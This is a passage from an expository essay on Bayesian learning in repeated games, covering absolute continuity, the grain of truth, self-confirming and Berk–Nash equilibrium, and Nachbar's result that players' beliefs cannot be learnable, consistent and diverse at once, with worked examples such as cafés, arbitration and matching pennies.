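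Σₐ P(a | h) × Q(h, a)/P(h, a) = Σₐ Q(h, a)/P(h) = Q(h)/P(h)

The probabilities P(h, a) cancel because P(a | h) is P(h, a)/P(h), and the terms Q(h, a) add up to Q(h). A quantity with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that cannot go below zero approaches a finite limit with probability one under P, the player's own beliefs. Absolute continuity extends this result to actual play, because any exception with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. It also ensures that the limit is above zero on almost every course of play that can actually occur.

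Once the ratio has settled, the two sets of forecasts must agree. By Bayes' rule, for any future event A,

Q(A | h) / P(A | h) = (the average final value of Z if A happens) / Z(h)

where the average uses the player's probabilities. If nothing still to come is likely to move the ratio far from its present value, the right-hand side is close to 1 for any event that the player thinks reasonably likely. The full proof has to handle rare continuations on which the ratio could still become very large, and QuantEcon's version does this by cutting the ratio off at a high value and showing that what lies above it does not matter in the limit.

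In the first prisoner's dilemma, the opponent actually cooperates until provoked, so an unbroken run of cooperation has probability 1 under Q. The ratio after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 rounds is 1, 1.5, 1.8, 1.93 and 1.98, and it approaches 2, the inverse of the prior probability for her actual strategy. After n rounds, the largest gap between the player's probability and the true probability of any future event is 1/(3ⁿ + 1), which is 1/82 after four rounds. This includes events in the distant future, such as whether she ever defects.

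### A player who never learns

Suppose instead that a player is certain his opponent chooses between left and right by tossing a fair coin every round, while she always plays left. After 100 lefts the likelihood ratio of the truth to his belief is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, and it doubles every round. "Left for ever" has probability one under the truth and zero under his beliefs. He notices nothing wrong, because every sequence of 100 fair tosses is equally improbable, and in round 101 he still gives left a probability of one half. The largest gap between his probabilities and the true ones stays at 1 for ever, as QuantEcon shows for any two distributions where one gives probability one to something the other rules out.

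An open-minded player may still fail to learn to predict his opponent, as Blume and Easley (1993) show with an example in *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning*. A player thinks that his opponent has written down an infinite sequence of lefts and rights in advance and will follow it. He considers every sequence possible and favours none. In each round he sees one more entry, and his posterior converges to the sequence she wrote. But he learns nothing about later entries from those he has seen, so his forecast stays at one half, the same as that of the player who was certain of the coin.

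Blume and Easley distinguish learning a parameter from predicting what happens next. An observer can learn the parameter and still predict badly, as happens here. In another of their examples, a number between 0 and 1 moves by a simple chaotic rule, and an observer learns in each round which half of the interval it was in. He estimates its starting point ever more precisely, but the rule magnifies his remaining uncertainty just as fast, so his forecasts approach even odds. An observer can also predict well without learning the parameter. If two hypotheses about a sequence of coins assign probabilities that grow closer together quickly enough, he may never find out which is true, but he will still forecast the probabilities for the next toss correctly.

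Absolute continuity concerns only a player's predictions. The player in the prisoner's dilemma needs to give positive probability to what will happen, but he can be quite wrong about why it happens.

### Grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is often quoted with a slightly stronger condition, that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. In Levy's formulation, the player's distribution P mixes the true distribution Q, with some weight λ above zero, and another distribution, with weight 1 − λ. A player who gives positive probability to his opponents' actual strategies satisfies this condition.

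A variation on the prisoner's dilemma shows that absolute continuity can hold without a grain of truth. The player again has the first prior, with probability 1/2 on cooperating until provoked and (1/3)ᵗ⁺¹ on defecting unprovoked after t rounds. Before the game, the opponent tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. She plans to cooperate for as many rounds as she tossed heads and then defect, so she defects after t rounds with probability (1/2)ᵗ⁺¹. The player gives each of these plans positive probability, so absolute continuity holds. A grain of truth would require some λ > 0 such that (1/3)ᵗ⁺¹ is at least λ × (1/2)ᵗ⁺¹ for every t. No such λ exists, because the ratio of the two probabilities, (2/3)ᵗ⁺¹, eventually falls below any positive number.

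He still learns to predict her. She is sure to defect at some point, and from then on he forecasts her correctly. Before that, his forecasts get worse. After three cooperative rounds, the true chance that she defects next is 1/2, but he puts it at 1/42. The theorem guarantees accurate forecasts eventually, but absolute continuity alone does not limit how many mistakes come first.

A grain of truth limits how many bad forecasts a player should expect to make. If the player's belief P(h) is at least λ times the true probability Q(h) for every history h, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio Q(h)/P(h) never exceeds ln(1/λ). Its expected value is a sum of one non-negative term per round, which measures how far the player's forecast for that round was from the truth. A forecast that is wrong by e or more about the probability of some event adds at least 2e², so the expected number of such rounds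 is at most ln(1/λ)/(2e²). With λ = 1/2, a player should expect fewer than 35 rounds with an error of 0.1 or more. With λ = 1/1,000, the limit is about 345. The game's complexity affects this limit only through λ, but in a complex game a prior spread over many strategies will usually give the true one very little weight.

### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

Once the forecasts have merged, each player best-responds to beliefs that play will not contradict. Kalai and Lehrer call this a subjective equilibrium. It is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because players may be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

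Suppose both prisoners cooperate in every round whatever the other does, but each believes that the other cooperates only until provoked. Each is playing a best response to his belief, and since neither ever defects, neither learns that the other would not retaliate. Their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could earn 5 a round by always defecting. But an outsider watching them could not distinguish them from two players who really would retaliate, and whose strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

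The same repair works generally. Everyone's behaviour on the path of play stays as it is, and after any move that one player was never going to make, the others respond as that player thought they would. Each player's deviations now give him exactly the payoff he expected, and he had already decided against them. The new strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium with the same path of play. The repair requires perfect monitoring because everyone has to see who deviated. It also requires independent beliefs, because the others must be able to carry out the expected response by separate strategies, without a shared signal.

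In the theorem, forecasts may still be slightly wrong after any finite time, so the step from correct forecasts to Nash equilibrium must also work when forecasts are only approximately correct. Kalai and Lehrer proved in a companion paper, *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1991), that for any ε > 0, if the players' forecasts are accurate enough, their play is within ε of the play that some ε-Nash equilibrium generates.

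Absolute continuity is both sufficient and necessary for players' forecasts of the entire future to become accurate. Kalai and Lehrer proved both directions, and Sandroni (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gives another proof of necessity. The condition is necessary because a player who gives probability zero to an event that can happen will still give it probability zero after any history in which it remains possible, so his forecast for that event never improves.

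### Less than certainty about the distant future

A player may not care about the entire future, especially if he discounts it. Sandroni uses a coordination game to show what such a player can ignore. Each player has a uniform prior over the other's fixed frequency of play. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player starts by giving the other's better action a probability of 1/2. That is more than the 1/3 needed to make top or left the best response, so they play top and left in the first round, and what they see encourages them to continue. After 100 rounds, each thinks it 99 per cent likely that the other will do the same in the next round. But the probability each gives to the other doing the same for the next k rounds is 101/(101 + k), which is 0.91 for 10 rounds and 0.09 for 1,000, and the probability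 of doing so for ever is zero. Each player therefore gives probability zero to the path of play that is certain to occur, so absolute continuity fails completely. They are nonetheless in a Nash equilibrium from the first round, and their forecasts for any fixed number of rounds ahead become arbitrarily accurate.

Sandroni proves that such short-run accuracy is enough for play to approach a Nash equilibrium over any fixed horizon. He also gives a condition, almost absolute continuity, that is both necessary and sufficient for this. Under this condition, a player's beliefs may fail absolute continuity, but some altered version of them must satisfy it, nearly always produce similar short-run forecasts, and still make his strategy nearly optimal. To prove necessity, Sandroni also assumes that players who randomise never give an action an arbitrarily small probability. *Compatible measures and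 merging* (1996), by Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky, weakens the requirement on forecasts further. They need to be accurate only about the near future and may fail in a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that play leads to ε-Nash equilibria, but they left open whether it must approach exact equilibria. The answer also depends on the horizon. They showed that it must over any fixed number of rounds, but Levy proved that it need not over the whole future, even when beliefs contain a grain of truth.

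Levy's counterexample has six players, who each choose left or right. Two of them, C and D, only want to coordinate with each other. The four others prefer left whenever D plays left. When D plays right, they get 0 from right, and from left they get

(probability that C plays left) − (the product of the other three's excesses over one half)

where a player's excess is the amount by which his probability of left exceeds 1/2. Suppose C is certain to play right, but the four wrongly give left a probability of 0.001. If each of them plays left with probability 0.6, the product is 0.1³ = 0.001, so left is worth exactly 0 to each and all four are willing to randomise this way. An error of 0.001 in their beliefs supports a departure of 0.1 in their play.

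Such rounds recur forever, and the excess δₙ shrinks each time. Between them, everyone plays left for longer and longer stretches. All six players gain too much from this to risk disturbing it, and the next chance to reward or punish anyone is too far off to matter. Levy lets δₙ shrink like 1/√n. The errors in belief, δₙ³, then have a finite sum, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. The squares δₙ² have an infinite sum, so someone with the complete infinite record would know for certain that the play did not come from any exact equilibrium.

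No finite record would show the difference so clearly, and the construction depends on payoffs that cancel exactly. Levy calls these payoffs highly non-generic and leaves open whether the result can occur in two-player games or in games with typical payoffs. ε-Nash equilibrium is close enough to equilibrium for most purposes, so I would not count the result against the theorem.

### Teaching the opponent

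A best response in a repeated game takes account of how the opponent will react, so Kalai and Lehrer's players may try to influence what others learn. Consider a game in which each of two players can yield or insist. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get 0. Suppose one player thinks his opponent is equally likely to insist for ever or to insist only until he has insisted three times in a row and then yield for ever. He is certain that she will insist in the first round, so he would yield if he cared only about that round.

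With a discount factor of 0.9, yielding in every round is worth 10 to him. If he insists for three rounds, gets nothing, and insists again in the fourth to see whether she gives way, his expected payoff is 14.6 if she does and 6.6 if she doesn't and he yields from the fifth round on. The average, 10.6, is more than 10, so he tries to teach her to give way. With a discount factor of 0.8, insisting is worth less on average than yielding, so he yields from the start.

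Now suppose that both players have this prior and a discount factor of 0.9. Both insist for four rounds. Each concludes that the other will never give way, and in round five both yield. Neither had given any probability to the other yielding then, so absolute continuity fails and Bayes' rule does not define a posterior. Each player's prior allowed for an opponent who learns but not for one who was also teaching. A prior that gave positive weight to every plan of the form "insist for t rounds, then yield" would have covered this case. With such priors, if one player planned to hold out longer, play would settle with that player insisting and the other yielding, and who got the 2 would depend on their priors and patience.

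*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) describes the grain of truth as a weaker form of the coordination in beliefs that Nash equilibrium requires. The example of the two teachers shows why. Ordinary cautious priors may not achieve this coordination. Nachbar (1996) found a potential conflict between predicting an opponent and optimising against her.

Teaching does more damage to theories in which players follow simple learning rules. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, studies rules that are uncoupled, meaning that a player uses his own payoffs and what he has seen but not his opponent's payoffs. Some uncoupled rules lead to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every finite game if all players follow them. Schipper asks whether a player would want to follow such a rule when the others do. His counterexample has two games for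 Rowena, who chooses the row, and Colin. In the first, the payoffs are:

| | Colin plays left | Colin plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena plays top | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena plays bottom | 17, 7 | 14, 6 |

In the first game, bottom is always better for Rowena, and left is Colin's best response to it, so the players learn to play bottom and left. In the second game, bottom gives Rowena only 15 against left and 9 against right, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Top is now always better for her, Colin's best response is right, and the players learn an equilibrium in which she earns 13. But Colin's payoffs are the same in both games, so his learning rule is too. If Rowena plays in the second game as she would in the first, he learns to play left, and she earns 15 while he earns 7 instead of 13.

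Schipper proves that the problem is general. A player facing an uncoupled learner of this kind can secure, on average over all games, at least the payoff from committing to an action first and letting the opponent respond. This is more than she gets by following the learning rule herself. The exceptions are games in which there is little to teach, such as those each player can solve by discarding his own dominated actions.

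The example is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which concerns equilibrium of the repeated game. Suppose Colin plays left in the first round and afterwards responds to whatever Rowena did last, and Rowena always plays bottom. If her discount factor is at least 1/3, this is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated second game. She could get 16 once by switching to top, but he would then play right and she would earn 13. The teacher's advantage is therefore one of the many outcomes that the theorem allows. The theorem does not support the hope that learning would justify the equilibrium of the one-round game, where Rowena earns 13.

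### Opponents with unknown payoffs

In one important case, players get a grain of truth without luck in choosing their priors. Suppose nature draws Ada's and Ben's costs once, independently of each other, and the two bakers then compete every day forever. They start in a Bayesian equilibrium, so Ben knows what Ada would do after every history if her cost were low and if it were high. If he thinks the two costs are equally likely, he gives probability 1/2 to the strategy she is actually using.

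The same argument works for any finite or countable list of types, provided that each has positive probability. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that the players will eventually play almost as if they knew each other's payoffs. Ben may still never learn Ada's costs. If both types of Ada cut prices every day, he can predict her without learning which one he faces. The corollary assumes that the players begin in equilibrium, so it explains how they come to cope with private information more than how they come to expect the right strategies from each other.

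In 1991 the economist James Jordan studied similar players who shared a common prior over payoffs. They cared only about the current round, and their beliefs approached Nash equilibria of the stage game, whereas patient players like Kalai and Lehrer's may settle on lasting cooperation. Norman cites two later results that replace the grain of truth with other assumptions. Jordan's 1995 result assumes common priors about payoffs. Yaw Nyarko's 1998 result requires only that the players' priors agree on which events have positive probability before anyone learns his own type.

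Both allow for so many possible payoffs that no single type has positive probability. Ben's forecast of Ada's play can then be correct on average across all the types that fit her record, yet badly wrong about what the real Ada, who knows her own costs, will do tomorrow. Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, found simple games with private payoffs in which players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

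## What happens to beliefs that play never tests?

A Bayesian player learns only from what he sees, and what he sees depends partly on what he does. Two players who cooperate in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma never find out whether the other would have retaliated against a defection. The same problem arises when there is no opponent, and it is easier to measure there.

### An option not worth trying

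A man drinks coffee every day at a café where the coffee is worth 0.5 to him. A new café opens across the road. He thinks its coffee is worth either 1 every day or nothing. He gives the first case a probability of 0.05, and one visit would show him which is true.

Suppose his discount factor is 0.9. If he visits, he loses 0.45 on average on the first day, because he gives up 0.5 for an expected 0.05. With probability 0.05 he then gains an extra 0.5 on every later day, which has a present value of 0.05 × 0.5 × 9 = 0.225. This is less than 0.45, so he stays where he is. If the new coffee is excellent, he will be wrong about it for the rest of his life, because he will never see any evidence against his belief.

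The 0.225 is the value of experimentation, the expected improvement in his later choices from what he learns in a trial. It grows with patience, and at a discount factor δ of 0.99 it is 2.475, so he crosses the road. In general, he tries the new café if the probability he gives the better case exceeds (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 1/11 when δ is 0.9 and 1/101 when δ is 0.99.

*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) gives an example in which no amount of patience is enough. In terms of the cafés, either one may now serve coffee worth 0, 0.5 or 1 on any day. The man gives probability 9/10 to the gloomy hypothesis that the old café always serves 0.5 and the new one always 0. He spreads the remaining 1/10 evenly over all the probabilities with which the two cafés might serve each quality. In fact, the old café always serves 0.5 and the new one always 1.

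He could test the gloomy hypothesis by crossing the road, but he thinks he can test it at a smaller loss by waiting. If it is false, he expects the old café to serve something other than 0.5 sooner or later, which would refute it. So he waits. The old café serves 0.5 every day, and after ten days he is more than 99.8 per cent sure of the gloomy hypothesis. Fudenberg and He prove that on every such day, at every discount factor, waiting is better than trying the new café.

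His prior gives probability zero to the exact truth, but long delays also occur in nearby cases. If the old café departs from 0.5 on one day in 1,000, he waits 1,000 days on average, and however patient he is, there are nearby cases in which the wait takes up most of the future he cares about. The example depends on his linking the two cafés. If he thought their qualities were independent, he would learn nothing about the new café's coffee from the old one's, and he would have no reason to wait.

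### Two partners and an arbitrator

In a game, untested beliefs can support an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps devised a three-player game that shows this, and *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) discusses a version of it. Suppose Ada and Ben now run one bakery together. Each year Ada either stays in the partnership or files for arbitration. If she stays, Ben has the same choice. If either of them files, an arbitrator, Clara, decides who gets the money without knowing who filed.

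| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 1 | 1 |
| Someone files, Clara favours Ada | 3 | 0 |
| Someone files, Clara favours Ben | 0 | 3 |

Ada expects Clara to favour Ben, and Ben expects Clara to favour Ada. Each expects to get nothing from filing, so both stay, year after year. Clara never has to rule, so neither partner learns anything about her, even though at least one of them is wrong.

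No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. Let p be the probability that Clara would favour Ada. Ada is right to stay only if 3p ≤ 1, and Ben only if 3(1 − p) ≤ 1. These conditions can't both hold, because adding them gives 3 ≤ 2.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) named the situation in which each player best-responds to his beliefs, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be wrong elsewhere. In a Nash equilibrium, beliefs are correct everywhere.

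Kalai and Lehrer turned such situations into Nash equilibria by letting the other players respond to a deviation exactly as the deviator feared. This method fails here because Clara would have to rule against Ada if Ada filed and against Ben if Ben filed, and she cannot tell which of them filed. If she could, staying would be a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty disappears with only two players, because there is no third player for them to disagree about. Fudenberg and Levine report that in two-player games a self-confirming equilibrium always has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, as long as everyone in the same role holds the same belief.

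Knowing Clara's motives can end the disagreement, but it doesn't always. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) studies players who use what they know of each other's payoffs. If Clara gains by favouring Ben whoever filed, both partners can work out that she will, and Ben files. But if she wants to rule against whoever filed, her best ruling depends on whom she suspects. Ada can reasonably think that Clara would suspect her, Ben can reasonably think that Clara would suspect him, and both keep staying.

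### What Kalai and Lehrer's players can see

Two assumptions in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem keep untested beliefs from undermining its result. Each player knows his own payoffs, so a matcher who has always shown heads knows what tails would have earned him against the same coins. He doesn't have to try tails to find out, as he would have to try a café. Players also see everyone's actions, so, unlike Clara, they know who deviated.

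If players do not know their own payoffs, the café problem returns. The arbitration problem returns if a round contains several moves and players see only the moves that were made, because they never see what Clara would have decided. Coarser information leaves even more beliefs untested. In a sealed-bid auction, for instance, bidders may learn only the winning bid.

Better information can also justify the common prior that Harsanyi and Aumann had to assume, provided people have played often and seen everything. Fudenberg and Levine describe this result for one-round games with private information, in which players see all the actions and nature's draws after each play. The self-confirming equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria with a common prior, because players who can learn their opponents' strategies from the data can also learn the probabilities of nature's draws.

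### How much patience helps

Fudenberg and Levine's 1993 steady-state model has a large population for each role in a game, so there are many Adas, many Bens and many Claras. Every period, players are matched at random, one from each population, to play once. Each sees only what happened in her own match. Players live for a fixed number of periods, and newcomers with untested priors replace those who leave. Each player assumes that the population she faces behaves in a fixed way, which is true in a steady state even though every individual is still learning. Nobody gains by teaching an opponent whom she will probably never meet again.

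Young players experiment, and older ones mostly use what they have learned. Fudenberg and Levine proved that steady states approach Nash equilibria as players become patient and long-lived, provided that lifetimes grow fast enough compared with patience. A young Ada would therefore file a few times to see what happens, and the outcome in which all Adas and Bens stay cannot last.

A false belief can survive if it concerns a move that players rarely get the chance to make. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006), Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a law from the code of Hammurabi that required a person accused of a crime to jump into the river. If he drowned, he was judged guilty, and if he survived, his accuser was put to death. The law makes sense only if the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

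Suppose the river drowns half of those who enter it, guilty or not. A crime is worth 1 to the criminal, a false accusation is worth 1 to the accuser, and death is worth −4 to either. An accuser who names the real criminal expects −2, because half the time the criminal survives and the accuser is put to death. Naming an innocent person would actually give him −1 on average, but if he believes that the innocent never drown, he expects −3. He therefore tells the truth, so a criminal expects 1 − 2 = −1 and is better off not committing the crime.

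Patient young people try a few crimes, find that they are accused and often drown, and stop. Accusers get to act only after a crime, and crimes are rare. Even a patient accuser has little reason to test a false accusation, because he may never have another chance to use what he learns. If the rulers had said instead that lightning strikes criminals, the same young people would soon have discovered that it does not. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the belief that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent can last among patient players, while the belief about lightning cannot. Their result explains how such a belief might persist, but it does not show that this one did.

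Earlier work left open whether play in the arbitration game still approaches Nash equilibrium if patience grows faster than lifetimes. Fudenberg and He prove that it does. In their version, each player survives to the next period with probability γ and discounts later payoffs by δ, so she plans as if her discount factor were δγ. As δ and γ both approach 1, at any relative speeds, every limit of the steady states is a Nash equilibrium.

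Part of the difficulty is that patience changes what there is to learn. In one example, commuters choose between road B, which has a known delay of 1/2, and road A, which has a delay of 1 with probability x, where x is the share of commuters using it. Newcomers expect that probability to be about 3/4. If commuters are impatient, with δγ below 1/3, nobody tries A, even though it would have no delay. As commuters become patient, half of them end up on A, and the chance of a delay there rises from 0 to 1/2. The average delay is 1/2 in both cases, so learning doesn't reduce it.

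Fudenberg and He therefore needed a limit on a patient player's losses that holds whatever the others do, not just a proof for each fixed x. They compare her with a player who tries every plan several times and then keeps the one with the best record. If that player expects to care about H periods, trying each plan about H^(2/3) times makes the average loss per period shrink in proportion to 1/H^(1/3), so a thousandfold longer horizon cuts it by a factor of ten. An optimal Bayesian does at least as well on average according to her own beliefs. To extend this guarantee to the opponents' actual behaviour, Fudenberg and He require that, across the whole range of possible behaviour, her prior never be too small relative to one with independent beliefs about each of the opponents' decisions.

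### Two players who wait for each other

Without that requirement, the result can fail however patient or long-lived the players are. Fudenberg and He's counterexample can be written as a variant of the arbitration game. In it, staying gives each partner 0.4, and arbitration gives 1 to one partner and nothing to the other. Clara also chooses blue or green ink for the register every year. The ink affects nobody's payoff, and the partners see it only at the end of the year.

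The more often Claras use blue, the more an Ada expects them to favour Ben, and the more a Ben expects them to favour Ada. Each partner also begins by thinking that the other will probably file soon, which would let the one who waits learn how Claras rule without filing. So both wait, and nobody ever files. In fact all the Claras use blue and would favour each partner half the time, and filing would be worth 0.5 to either partner.

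An Ada who has seen n years of this expects to wait another n + 2 years, on average, for a Ben to file. If nothing else changed, a patient Ada would eventually file herself. But she has also seen blue ink n times. Filing would be worthwhile if Claras who use blue would favour her more than 40 per cent of the time, and she gives that a probability of 3/(10(n + 2)).

| Years of blue ink and no filing | Expected wait for Ben to file | Probability that filing is worthwhile |
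|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 0.15 |
| 10 | 12 years | 0.025 |
| 100 | 102 years | 0.003 |

Filing looks less promising at the same rate as the wait grows, so she never files. If she thought the ink was unrelated to the rulings, the probability would stay at 0.15.

Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022) stated in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* that the limits of such steady states must be Nash equilibria when players see the whole course of their own matches. They conjectured that the same holds whenever players see at least enough to know their own payoffs. The arbitration example is a counterexample to both claims, because its outcome is not a Nash equilibrium even though its priors are smooth, leave out no possible behaviour, and treat different opponents as independent. Fudenberg and He corrected their earlier paper, using the AI models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable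 5.2 to generate the proofs and look for counterexamples.

The failure comes from a prior in which favourable rulings become vanishingly unlikely, compared with unfavourable ones, as green ink becomes rare. If Ada merely thought that ink and rulings were somewhat related, the theorem would still hold. A real person might well hold the more extreme belief, since people often judge how someone will act in an untested situation from how they act in a familiar one.

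### A prior that leaves out the truth

In these examples, the evidence that would correct a player's beliefs never appears. But even a player who sees such evidence every day can fail to learn from it if his prior excludes the truth.

Suppose Rowena goes to the park on dry days, which are two thirds of all days, and to the library on wet ones. Colin can see the weather too, and he earns 1 whenever he goes to the same place as she does. But he is certain that the weather has no effect on her, so he considers only hypotheses of the form "she goes to the park with probability q". The average logarithm of the probability that such a hypothesis gives to a day's observation is

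(2/3) ln q + (1/3) ln(1 − q)

which is largest at q = 2/3. Colin's posterior settles there. He goes to the park every day and meets her two thirds of the time, when he could meet her always. Fudenberg and Levine give an example with this structure, based on Philippe Jehiel's theory of players who lump different situations together.

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when a prior leaves out the truth, the posterior generally concentrates on the remaining hypotheses that fit the data best. In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo built on this result to define Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to a belief that includes only the hypotheses that best fit the data everyone's strategies produce. If each player's best-fitting hypothesis matches those data exactly, the result is a self-confirming equilibrium.

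Which hypothesis fits best can depend on what the player does. A fictitious player always defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If his opponent plays tit-for-tat, the best-fitting probability that she cooperates is 0, but it would be 1 if he always cooperated. He ends up believing that she never cooperates, although she defects only in response to his own defections.

Fudenberg and Levine defend priors like Colin's as an approximation to a very strong conviction, which would take a long time to overcome, but Colin would overcome one quickly. Suppose he gave a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that Rowena follows the weather. Each dry day would multiply the odds of this hypothesis against q = 2/3 by 1.5, and each wet day by 3, so he would think it as likely as not after about 22 days. Colin's error lasts only if he gives the truth a probability of zero or does not use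 all of his data, for instance because he remembers how often Rowena went to the park but not what the weather was.

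## Can beliefs be broad and still include optimal play?

Colin failed to learn because his prior ruled out what Rowena was doing. The natural remedy is a prior that rules nothing out. If that were enough, any two players with such priors would learn to predict each other, and by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem their play would come to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

No prior is broad enough to let a player learn to predict every opposing strategy. Suppose the matcher has the uniform prior, so his probability for heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n rounds. The mismatcher can show heads whenever this probability is one half or less, and tails otherwise. She then alternates, starting with heads, while his probabilities for heads run 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. He never gives the side she shows a probability above one half. She can do the same against any prior, because every prior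 amounts to a rule that turns histories into forecasts. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives this argument and explains the result informally by noting that there are uncountably many strategies but only countably many finite histories from which to learn about them.

Statisticians had already found a version of this problem. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster must be certain, by her own prior, that she will turn out to be calibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, replied by constructing a climate in which she is miscalibrated whatever she forecasts. If her forecast is one half or less, the true chance of rain is her forecast plus one half. If it is more, the true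 chance is one minus her forecast. Rain falls on 80 per cent of the days when she forecasts 30 per cent, and on 20 per cent of the days when she forecasts 80.

So every prior has to leave something out. Nachbar proved in the published version of his paper (1997) that in many games no reasonable set of strategies can be small enough for players to learn, be broad enough not to assume that they already agree, and include the strategies they will want to use. He generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005).

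### Three strategies that leave out the best one

Nachbar illustrates the problem with matching pennies. Each player thinks the other is using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or tossing a fair coin every round. Suppose the matcher thinks "always heads" is slightly more likely than "always tails", and the mismatcher thinks the reverse. Both then play heads in the first round, and the matcher wins it.

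Each now knows that the other is not using "always tails" and expects heads again. He therefore shows heads, she shows tails, and she wins. He has now seen her show both sides, so he is certain that she is tossing a coin. Both sides then seem equally good to him, so he may as well stay with heads. She sees heads every time and keeps showing tails. He loses every round from the second on, and from the third on he puts the chance that she shows heads at one half.

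Both players always choose best responses to their beliefs. Each would have learned to predict the other if the other had played any of the three strategies. But each player's best responses depend on the other's past play, which is not true of any of the three strategies. So each player uses a strategy that the other's prior left out.

### Learnability, consistency and diversity

Let S₁ be the set of strategies that player 2 considers possible for player 1, and S₂ the set that player 1 considers possible for player 2. Nachbar states three conditions on these sets.

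The sets are *learnable* if the players come to forecast each other correctly whenever both use strategies from them. Let f(a | h) be player 1's forecast that player 2 will take action a after history h. For every s₁ in S₁ and s₂ in S₂, player 1 must give positive probability to every finite history that can occur. For every η > 0, it must also be true with probability one that

|s₂(a | h) − f(a | h)| < η for every action a

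in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Player 2's forecasts must meet the same requirement.

The sets are *consistent* if each player has a best response in the set of strategies the other considers possible. Formally, for every ε > 0, S₁ must contain a strategy that is within ε of optimal for player 1 after every history he thinks can occur, given his beliefs at that point, and S₂ must contain such a strategy for player 2. The condition applies after every such history because discounting makes payoffs in round 1,000 count for almost nothing in round 1, so a plan could be nearly optimal at the start and terrible when round 1,000 arrives.

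The third condition, *caution and symmetry*, keeps the sets diverse. A strategy is like a machine that takes in a history and produces an action. A cautious player who thinks that his opponent might have a certain machine should also allow for the same machine with its outputs relabelled, so that it produces tails wherever it used to produce heads. Symmetry adds that if one player might have a machine, so might the other. Formally, for every pure strategy s₁ in S₁, meaning one that never randomises, and every function γ from player 1's actions to player 2's, S₂ must contain a pure strategy s₂ such that

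s₂(h) = γ(s₁(h))

in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds when s₁ and s₂ play each other. The same must hold with the players reversed. In addition, every randomising strategy in a set needs a pure companion in that set, which only ever takes actions that the randomising strategy chooses with a probability above some fixed number ξ > 0.

It is easy to satisfy any two of the conditions. The table shows this for matching pennies, with suitable priors over each set.

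| Strategies each player considers possible | Learnable | Consistent | Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads, always tails, fair coin | yes | no | yes |
| The same probabilities every round, as in fictitious play | yes | no | yes |
| All strategies that remember at most the last k rounds | yes | no | yes |
| Only the equilibrium strategy, a fair coin every round | yes | yes | no |
| All strategies | no | yes | yes |

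The diversity condition is weak, since a set containing only "always heads" and "always tails" meets it. A set containing only the equilibrium strategy, which is to flip a fair coin, fails the condition because it includes no pure strategy.

### The games it applies to

The theorem compares two numbers for each player. One is the most he can guarantee himself with a single definite action:

M₁ = max over a₁ of [min over a₂ of u₁(a₁, a₂)]

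Here u₁ is player 1's payoff in one round, and a₁ and a₂ are the players' actions. The other number is his minmax payoff, the lowest average to which his opponent can hold him by randomising if he knows her probabilities and responds as well as he can:

m₁ = min over α₂ of [max over α₁ of u₁(α₁, α₂)]

where α₁ and α₂ are probabilities over actions. If M is below m for both players, then for any beliefs and any discount factor, no sets of strategies are learnable, consistent and diverse.

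In matching pennies, the matcher can guarantee himself only −1 with either side, because the other penny may differ, so M is −1. If he knows the mismatcher's probabilities, he can always average at least 0, but he can't do better when the mismatcher flips a fair coin, so m is 0. The two people on the narrow path each earn 1 when they take different sides and 0 when they block each other, so M is 0 and m is 1/2. M is also less than m in rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games.

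For impatient players the theorem covers more games, namely all those in which neither player has a weakly dominant action. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where M and m are both 1. An impatient player in that game will defect whatever he believes, so even a very small set of strategies can include a best response, "always defect".

### The evil twin

Nachbar calls an opponent's strategy the evil twin of a player's strategy if the player, once he learned to predict it, would find that his own strategy was not even close to optimal. In matching pennies, the evil twin of any pure strategy for the matcher always shows the opposite side, so the matcher loses every round.

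He might lose for a long time without finding out what is happening, as in the example with three strategies. But suppose he does learn to predict the twin, and is 99 per cent sure of the twin's next 30 moves. If he is right and continues with s, he loses all 30 rounds. At best, he wins all 30 if he is wrong, and wins every later round either way. With a discount factor of 0.9, his expected total is then only about −9, and he could get 0 by tossing a coin. His strategy is therefore not a best response to his beliefs.

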